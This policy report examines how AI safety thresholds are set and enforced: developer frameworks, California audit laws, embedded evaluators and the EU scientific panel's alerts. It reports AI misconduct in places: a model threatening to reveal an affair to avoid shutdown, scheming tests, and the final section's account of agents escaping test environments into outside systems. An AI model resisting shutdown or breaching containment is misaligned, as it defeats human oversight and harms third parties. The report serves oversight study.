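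| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | The same two levels | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The same two levels | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could do the work of "any team" improving AI at Google at roughly equal cost |
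| What follows | Anthropic maintains existing safeguards, pursues security and monitoring projects, and reports on risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Google assesses the remaining risk before release and applies adequate security |

Because of these differences, a model that could do all of a company's AI research at four times the human cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but apparently not Google DeepMind's automation threshold. The words "any team" could also mean either a single team or every team. A company can interpret its own wording as it likes until someone challenges it, but a court would have to settle the meaning.

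Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind attaches a test score to these thresholds. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details of the evaluations for deciding whether a model has passed one, and Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower tier but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A regulator will find it hard to prove a breach when the binding promise is only to exercise judgement.

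### When the developer can edit the trigger

A developer that controls its own threshold can rewrite the policy as a model gets close, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Under the old policy, a model would have crossed the next threshold for AI research once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic would then have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

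Two weeks later the rewrite removed that threshold and the obligation attached to it. Williams and Freund explain that the new policy has a single threshold for AI research, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The old policy used that definition for its higher level. The stricter security standard, meant to withstand theft by states, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

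There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the threshold because it was about to cross it. It published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway, and the new policy adds regular risk reports that can cover unreleased models. But outsiders cannot tell whether the change was a sincere correction or a convenient one, and they would have the same doubt under a law that let companies set their own thresholds.

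Anthropic itself said it had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the cost rule, even an honest developer will tend to choose a higher pass mark than the public would, because a false alarm mostly harms the developer while a miss mostly harms the public.

Anthropic's main defence is that risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and pointed out that the rewrite had not weakened any existing safeguard. They also worried that competitors would use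 the change as an excuse to loosen their own commitments without adding comparable reports. Their argument is persuasive for voluntary promises, where the alternative was probably a pledge that nobody could enforce. It also supports binding every developer by law, which they think Anthropic should have advocated more strongly.

Anthropic has kept changing the policy. It clarified the AI research threshold in April, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and by July had issued five versions in under five months. The changes may all have been improvements, but they would make it difficult for a regulator to say which threshold applied to a particular model.

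SB 53 limits this freedom only partly. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and which also covers cyberattacks, so the February rewrite did not by itself change the company's legal commitments. Before the law took effect, Anthropic argued that it would prevent companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly", but a company may still abandon them openly.

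Suppose Firm D promises in its framework to tighten security once a model can automate the work of a junior researcher. In March its engineers conclude that the next model will probably qualify. On 1 April, before the model reaches that threshold, the firm raises it to the work of a whole research department. The firm must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need anyone's approval, and the stricter security is never required.

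A legislature could prevent this by letting developers tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only for models whose training has not begun. A mistaken threshold would still apply to current models, which is the rigidity Anthropic wanted to escape. A regulator would therefore need the power to grant exceptions. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would go further. It would apply to models with capabilities strong enough to pose catastrophic risks, use revenue and spending thresholds to cover very large developers, and make those developers answer to a government agency that could act on their test results. The agency would still need to decide how to run the tests and which capabilities count as strong enough.

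## Who decides that a trigger has been crossed?

The developer knows the most about its model but also has the largest stake in whether a trigger has been crossed. People with no stake depend on others for their information. The table compares seven possible deciders, with rough estimates of their speed.

| Decider | What it can see | Whom it depends on | How fast it acts | Who can overrule it | What happens if it is wrong |
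|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including unreleased models and abandoned tests | Investors and customers | Days to weeks | A regulator or court, if a law gives them the power | The public bears most of the cost of a missed danger, and the company most of the cost of a false alarm |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand, which in the EU includes the model | Its government, and the developer's records | Weeks to months | Courts | The company can appeal, but the duties may apply in the meantime |
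| Government testing institute | Models and tools that developers agree to share | Ministers, and the developers' consent | Weeks, often around a release | Nobody needs to, because its findings bind nobody | The developer may act on a false result or ignore a true one |
| Paid outside verifier | What its contract allows | The client, which can hire someone else | Weeks to months | The client can ignore it, and the state may strike it off a register | A mistaken clean report may help the developer in court |
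| Expert panel | Published research, and what authorities and developers provide | The authority that appoints it | Months | The authority it advises | The authority can decline to follow it |
| Court | What the parties put in evidence | The parties and their experts | Months to years | A higher court | An appeal may succeed after the model has been on sale for a year |
| Legislature | Hearings and its agencies' reports | Voters and parties | A year or more | A later legislature, or sometimes a court | The mistake stays in force until an amendment passes |

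Existing laws give several parties a role in the decision. In the EU, the provider notifies the Commission, which accepts or rejects the provider's arguments. The scientific panel can send alerts, and a court can review the outcome. American state laws omit most of the steps between the developer's own decision and court review. A developer decides which duties apply to it, and if the Attorney General disagrees, a court may be the first independent body to examine the question.

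Courts could also use triggers that no legislature has written. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a judge could treat a model's training compute as evidence that its developer should have foreseen harm. A judge could do this without an AI statute, but only after someone has been harmed. Anthropic's draft bill, which a later section covers, also gives courts a role.

### Two declarations by developers

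OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and rated the model Critical for cyber capabilities on 1 September. It made both judgements itself, under its own framework.

No law described so far attaches a duty to that label. OpenAI had presumably passed California's compute and revenue thresholds before August. In the EU, the provider of a systemic-risk model has the same list of duties whether it rates the model High or Critical, although the AI Office could cite a Critical rating when judging whether the safeguards were adequate.

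The Critical label may have had an indirect effect in California. If OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, then from 1 September the Attorney General could have sought a penalty if the company skipped the safeguards that the framework requires while a Critical model is in development. OpenAI's own announcement would have triggered this enforceable duty. Without the announcement, the Attorney General would have had to use evidence held by OpenAI to show that the company had misapplied its framework.

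When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured twenty concessions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This affects how the board should decide, but it sets no capability threshold, and other developers have not made the same agreement.

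Several bodies could have checked the Critical rating. The AI Office can evaluate a model on the EU market, and government institutes can test one if its developer agrees. Outsiders have less reason to doubt a company that says its model is over a threshold than one that says its model is under, although a company that warns about its model's hacking skill is also advertising that skill.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the lower, and CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, is the higher. In its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It revised CB-2 in May 2026, so judgements made before and after that month may rest on different definitions.

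No statute refers to CB-1 or CB-2, and crossing a threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy does not by itself change what California can enforce. SB 53's ban on materially false statements would cover a lie about CB-2 but would be hard to apply to an honest misjudgement.

METR has done the kind of checking that CB-2 would need, though on other risks. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, then a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the public report to be updated to match. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support them. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is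 to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR criticised Anthropic's argument but did not find that the risk was high. Under current law, that criticism has no legal consequences. Anthropic decides whether its own threshold has been crossed, and its judgment that it has not still stands.

### What government institutes may test

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the two government bodies that do the most to test American frontier models, but they need developers' agreement to get access. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which reproduces parts of an OpenAI statement, the company signed voluntary agreements with both. From May 2025, UK AISI tried to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's Agent product and GPT-5, working on a weekly cycle with tools unavailable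 to the public.

That is closer access than most outsiders get, and it let OpenAI strengthen its safeguards while the tests were still running. But a voluntary agreement leaves the developer free to choose which models to share and when. A finding by either institute is not a trigger under the EU Act or the three state laws, and neither institute certifies that a developer has crossed a statutory threshold. If UK AISI concluded that a model met OpenAI's definition of Critical, OpenAI would still decide whether to rate it that way.

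A legislature could change this by requiring access and giving the institute's finding legal effect. That might harm the institutes' present relationships with developers, because a company that shares an early model to get free expert help would hesitate more if the same tests could delay the release.

Testers and developers also have to protect information from each other. A developer that sees the test questions can train its model on them, and some biology questions are dangerous to publish. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes partial solutions. In one trial, a secure computation on a confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute. In another, an outside group tested a Google model, and Google DeepMind's staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect hidden prompts to matter most in cybersecurity and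 in government tests. Hiding the prompts keeps a developer from training its model on them, but the developer still chooses which model to submit.

### What California's verifiers can certify

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Neither lets anyone certify that a model has crossed a trigger.

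The first version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models as safe and withdraw the certificate if a model fell short, according to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. By June 2026, the bill proposed a state commission that would write safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee's analysis described the verification organisations in that draft as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum.

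The legislature dropped the certificates, the presumption and the commission. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

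AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone must register with the state before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". The term covers an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

| | Verification organisation (SB 813) | Registered auditor (AB 1405) |
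|---|---|---|
| Starts | Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| What it assesses | The risks of an AI system, and how to measure them | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No |
| What it reports | Its own methods and funding changes, yearly, to the agency and legislature | Results, deficiencies and gaps in access, to the audited company |
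| What it may certify | Nothing with automatic legal effect | That it conducted the audit as the law requires |
| Can it declare a trigger met? | No | No |

Suppose Firm D, the large developer from the earlier California example, has a framework that requires tighter security once a model reaches a stated level in biology. Its staff conclude that a new model has not reached that level. In 2029 the firm hires a registered auditor, who finds that the staff skipped half the tests the framework prescribes. The auditor must report this to Firm D, along with measures that would fix it, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the Attorney General. The auditor also does not decide whether the model reached the level. The report might be used in court in a later dispute, which would be awkward for the firm.

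The audit could still change the firm's behaviour, because its executives would know about the skipped tests and could hardly claim an innocent mistake. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the two laws as groundwork for mandatory audits and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". That is plausible, but Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028, and the law allows the registry to open as late as 2029.

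### Who pays the checker

Both California laws allow the audited company to pay its auditor. SB 813 permits payment at reasonable market rates as long as neither the fee nor its amount depends on the result. Under AB 1405, reasonable compensation is not by itself a conflict of interest. The law bars auditors from reviewing their own work, from seeking a job with the company during the audit, and from assigning anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous twelve months, had a material role in the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait a year after the audit before joining the company, but the final version lets them join as soon as their part in the audit ends.

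These rules address the crudest form of pressure. They do less about the pressure to win repeat business, since an auditor known for harsh reports may lose clients even if no contract mentions results.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a time, with access to internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would match this. At the White House on 29 September, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that pledge is voluntary, and without uniform rules the evaluators negotiate with much more powerful companies.

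Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Faculty may do excellent work, but Accenture could lose other business with Anthropic if the findings are unwelcome.

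Nonprofits can avoid the developer's money, but then somebody else has to fund them. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" By mid-October Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

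Control over publication may matter as much as money. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, mainly to protect trade secrets. Amodei had promised the opposite in September. Anthropic disputed this account, saying that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports. The companies' concern is reasonable, since an evaluator who works for two rivals could carry secrets between them. One remedy under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once, which is a drawback in a field with so few qualified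 groups.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for models acting against their developer's intentions.
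- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the four groups are good choices and the projects worthwhile, but argues that their access falls well short of an employee's. Evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which anyone deciding whether a developer had crossed a trigger in its framework would need to check.

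The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, remaining staff may become more careful about what they tell evaluators.

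None of this proves that payment or access terms have changed a finding about an AI model. METR published an unfavourable review of a company that had given it confidential documents, which is some evidence against such influence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and stated that, apart from noted exceptions, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But a developer that expects a bad review can refuse to take part or agree only to a narrow study, and readers of the published reviews would not see that effect. A statute that required access and let a public body assign the evaluators would remove much of the problem, even if developers still paid for the evaluations through a general fee.

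### The burden of proof

When evidence is inconclusive, whether a trigger has been crossed depends on who has the burden of proof. A law can impose duties only after someone shows that a model is dangerous, or it can impose them unless the developer shows that it is not. OpenAI used the second standard when it said it could not rule out a Critical rating.

A hypothetical test shows how much turns on this. Suppose 10 percent of models at a certain scale are dangerous, and the test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that the test does not flag is dangerous with probability

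(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3 percent.

One legislature imposes duties only if danger is more likely than not, while another imposes them if the probability is at least 2 percent, roughly the level in the earlier cost example.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is dangerous | Duties if someone must show danger (above 50%) | Duties unless the developer shows safety (below 2%) |
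|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | No | Yes |
| Test flags the model | 64% | Yes | Yes |
| Test does not flag it | 2.3% | No | Yes, just |
| Two independent tests do not flag it | 0.5% | No | No |

Under the first law, a developer that runs no tests has no extra duties, so it has a reason not to test. Under the second, it has a reason to test twice with different methods, because the last row holds only if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. If neither test gives the model tools, for example, both would miss the same ability.

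The best argument for placing the burden on the developer is that it controls the model and most of the evidence. Amodei proposed something similar in a June 2026 essay, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. He wanted qualified third parties to test models above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, and government to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards, as it would for an aircraft.

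Unlike aviation, however, AI has no agreed ways to show that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and that OpenAI paused access. A regulator that had accepted those evaluations as proof of safety would have been wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model.

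Evidence of danger can be just as weak. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which UK AISI criticised tests for "scheming", or secret misbehaviour by models, because many relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being switched off, but the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to rule out its other options. The experiment shows what a model can do in that situation. It would be poor grounds for halting a release, as a developer's lawyers would argue.

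A strict rule that developers must prove safety could therefore stop nearly everything, while a strict rule that the state must prove danger could stop almost nothing until after an accident. The burden of proof should depend on the duty. Giving an evaluator access or running further tests disrupts a developer's work very little, so reasonable suspicion should be enough to require either unless the developer can dispel it. A halt is much more disruptive, so an authority ordering one should have to give reasons that a court can examine quickly. The authority should also be able to hold a refusal to test against the developer.

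## What can an independent scientific panel do?

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. It can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning that explains the panel's suspicion about a particular model. It cannot classify a model, order a test or fine anyone.

*Article 68* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* contains the detailed rules. The Commission selects up to 60 experts after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. No country may have more than three experts, and each EEA country should have at least one if a suitable candidate applies.

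Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, blamed the quotas on pressure from member states and asked whether countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the work. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wanted specialists who had tested frontier models independently of the companies that built them. The European Commission's membership list suggests that the quotas did less harm than he feared. Eleven of the 60 members come from outside the European Economic Area, including Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the 2023 paper that called for automatic triggers. The panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR.

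During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban does not cover past jobs, so it did not exclude Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including the interests of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

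The regulation does not specify whether an evaluator's contract with a provider, such as those that Apollo Research and METR have with OpenAI, counts against a panel member who works for the evaluator. Counting such contracts would exclude some of the specialists Zenner wanted.

### Following an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, which suits a step that imposes no duties by itself. The first ground requires a particular model and a particular risk, so general worry about AI would not be enough.

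The second ground could fill a gap in the notification system. The developer in the earlier example matched the best models with only 8 × 10^24 operations and would not have to notify the Commission, so someone else would have to notice the model.

Suppose three panel members notice a model's test results and want to raise an alert. They can start preparing it without asking the AI Office. They must set out the facts and their reasons and give a contact point for the provider, and they may add information they gathered themselves. At least 31 of the 60 members must then vote for the alert. Because the rule requires a majority of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If six members sit out the vote because of conflicts of interest, 31 of the other 54 must agree.

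The panel's own rules could make it easier to issue an alert. The regulation lets the panel adopt a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing, though it does not specify whether alerts can pass this way. An earlier draft required a qualified majority for alerts, which the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called an unnecessarily high bar, since an alert does not automatically put a model in the class. The final text requires a simple majority.

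If the panel sends the alert on 23 March, the AI Office should decide by 6 April, because it has two weeks from receiving a complete alert. If it asks for more information on 1 April, the alert becomes incomplete until the members answer. If they answer on 15 April, the two weeks would apparently run to 29 April. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office can ask for more information.

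The AI Office then either starts measures, such as a request for documents or an evaluation of the model, or closes the alert. Before starting measures, it has to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures. The Commission decides separately whether to designate the model, and the two-week limit does not cover that decision. The developer in the example could therefore wait months to learn whether its model is in the class.

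According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding text in Article 90 is weaker and provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert, but it is free not to act.

### Asking for company information

The panel can also ask a provider for documents. This takes fewer votes than an alert, but it is a weaker power because the AI Office has to agree before the request reaches the provider. The request must come from a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

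| | Qualified alert | Request for company information |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start one | Any members | A rapporteur |
| Support needed, with 60 members | 31 | 20 |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
| If the AI Office agrees | It opens measures, and three members advise | The Commission asks the company, and up to three members see the reply |
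| If the AI Office disagrees | It closes the alert, with no stated duty to give reasons | It must give the panel its reasons |
| What the AI Board learns | That measures are about to start | All requests and decisions, in regular reports |

The last two rows are odd because the AI Office must explain a refusal to ask a company for documents, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it closed a warning that most of the panel supported.

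The two powers also work poorly together. Members can start an alert themselves, but the Commission appoints rapporteurs after consulting the panel's chair. Members who suspect that a model poses a risk may therefore have to persuade the Commission to appoint one of them before they can seek the data that would confirm it. They would also be working unpaid, because the Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

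If the AI Office agrees, the rapporteur and two contributors get access to the company's reply for a limited time. They must first describe how they will keep it confidential, and the AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. The other members would have to vote on any alert without seeing the reply.

Panel members can also use published research and their own experiments. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat arrange a hearing with companies, academics or others, and the hearing's conclusions must be public. But the panel can get a company's unpublished test results and incident logs only if the company volunteers them or the Commission demands them.

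### What the panel has done

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, while the call for experts was still open, and the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026. That was two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

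On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The meeting covered incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and AI systems that help to build their successors. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the AI Office had already sent providers of the most advanced models its first requests for information, covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

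The panel then contributed to a more specific set of questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates these questions to Friday 6 November, four weeks after the special meeting, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts the Commission's approach to the companies in October.

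The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office briefed the members on its enforcement work, and they discussed how to begin work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Almost six months after their appointment, they were still deciding the scope of that work.

There is no public record of any qualified alert. The Commission's account of the November meeting does not mention one, and neither does Bloomberg's report of 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. An alert could have gone unpublished, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but not its alerts.

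An alert over the summer's incidents would have told the AI Office little, since it already knew about them and was using its powers, so the lack of one is not a sign of failure. The panel's questions may have been more useful, because they shaped a demand that the companies had to answer. But the Commission's account does not make clear whether the panel used its formal power to request information, or whether any member may read the replies.

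### What an alert adds

An alert is most valuable when the AI Office has missed something or does not want to act. The panel can catch what the Office has missed only if its members know something the Office does not. That could easily happen with a small developer's model that researchers are already testing. It is less likely with an unreleased model at a large company, where the panel depends on information that passes through the Office.

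The AI Office's own information is incomplete. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Access to models has also been difficult. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* observed that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering such access. The Commission has since gained the power to demand access for evaluations, which should help, but panel members take part in evaluations only if the Commission appoints them.

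In the second case, the AI Office has the facts but hesitates for other reasons. Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. If the AI Office closed an alert about an American model, outsiders might never learn that the panel had sent it.

The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to prevent this by publishing alerts, without naming the model or provider, and a summary of what the AI Office decided. The final regulation includes neither. An alert rests on suspicion, so publishing it could damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. Removing names might not help much when so few companies build frontier models. Publishing the decision some months later, with the reasons, would reduce the harm and still hold the AI Office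 accountable.

### Two older alert bodies

The European Systemic Risk Board was created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers to the EU's financial system. Its voting members include the governors of the national central banks. It can issue non-binding warnings and recommendations to governments and regulators. Under its founding regulation, recipients of a recommendation, though not of a warning, must report what they have done about it or justify doing nothing, a rule known as "act or explain".

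This can work slowly, as it did with Germany's housing market. The Board adopted a warning about German house prices and mortgage lending in June 2019 and published it that September. It followed with a recommendation in December 2021. In January 2022 Germany's financial regulator announced that banks would have to hold more capital, including an extra buffer against home loans. That was about two and a half years after the warning but only six weeks after the recommendation.

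The pandemic accounts for part of the delay. German officials also had their own reasons to act, so the recommendation may not have caused the change. The Board had also asked for a law letting the regulator limit borrowing relative to income, which Germany had not passed by mid-2024. "Act or explain" allows a government to do part of what the Board wants and explain why it left out the rest.

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts to advise on whether an outbreak is an international emergency. WHO publishes the committee's view, but the Director-General alone makes the decision. Declaring an emergency leads to non-binding recommendations to governments on matters such as travel and trade.

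This procedure can be quick, but only once someone starts it. WHO announced the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the committee did not meet until August, when more than 900 people had died. The Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, as soon as the committee had advised it. An independent review led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustified. The EU panel has an advantage because its members can begin an alert without waiting for the AI Office to call them.

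Expert committees can also cause delay. During the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the committee advised against a declaration at three meetings between October 2018 and June 2019, then supported one in July. In January 2020 it was divided over COVID-19 at its first meeting and supported a declaration a week later. In July 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox even though nine members opposed it and six supported it. If the EU panel had voted the same way, it would have issued no alert, although the AI Office could still have acted on its own.

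Declaring an emergency quickly does not guarantee that governments will respond. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf found in 2021 that WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency about a week earlier, at the first meeting of its emergency committee. It also found that most governments did too little in the month after the declaration, a much greater loss of time.

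| | EU scientific panel | European Systemic Risk Board | WHO Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The panel's members | The Board | WHO's Director-General |
| Who decides what happens | AI Office | The government or regulator addressed | The Director-General, then governments |
| Must the recipient explain inaction? | No stated duty | Yes, for recommendations | No general duty on governments |
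| Does the public see the advice? | No stated duty to publish alerts | If two-thirds of the votes favour publication | Yes |
| Speed in practice | No known alert | About 30 months from the German warning to new capital rules | More than four months for Ebola in 2014, about a week from the first COVID-19 meeting |

Of the three, the EU panel has the shortest formal deadline, and only it reports to a body with power over companies. But that body is not under the kind of duty to respond that makes the Board's recommendations awkward to ignore, and the panel has no public record of disagreement like WHO's. The Commission could add both by amending its own implementing regulation, without reopening the AI Act.

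### The UN's panel

The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The main task of its 40 members is to summarise existing research in a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend any. The panel cannot issue alerts or demand information from companies, and no authority has to respond if the report describes a dangerous model.

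## Do the triggers reach models that have not been released?

Many legal duties on AI, such as California's transparency report, begin only when a developer releases a model. But a dangerous ability can appear months earlier, during training or while the developer's own staff use the model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the first users of their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The AI Office, with input from the scientific panel, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped during testing. The model most responsible for the worst escape was not on sale.

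### The escapes of July 2026

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the safeguards used in its commercial products and meant to confine the models to an isolated test environment. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

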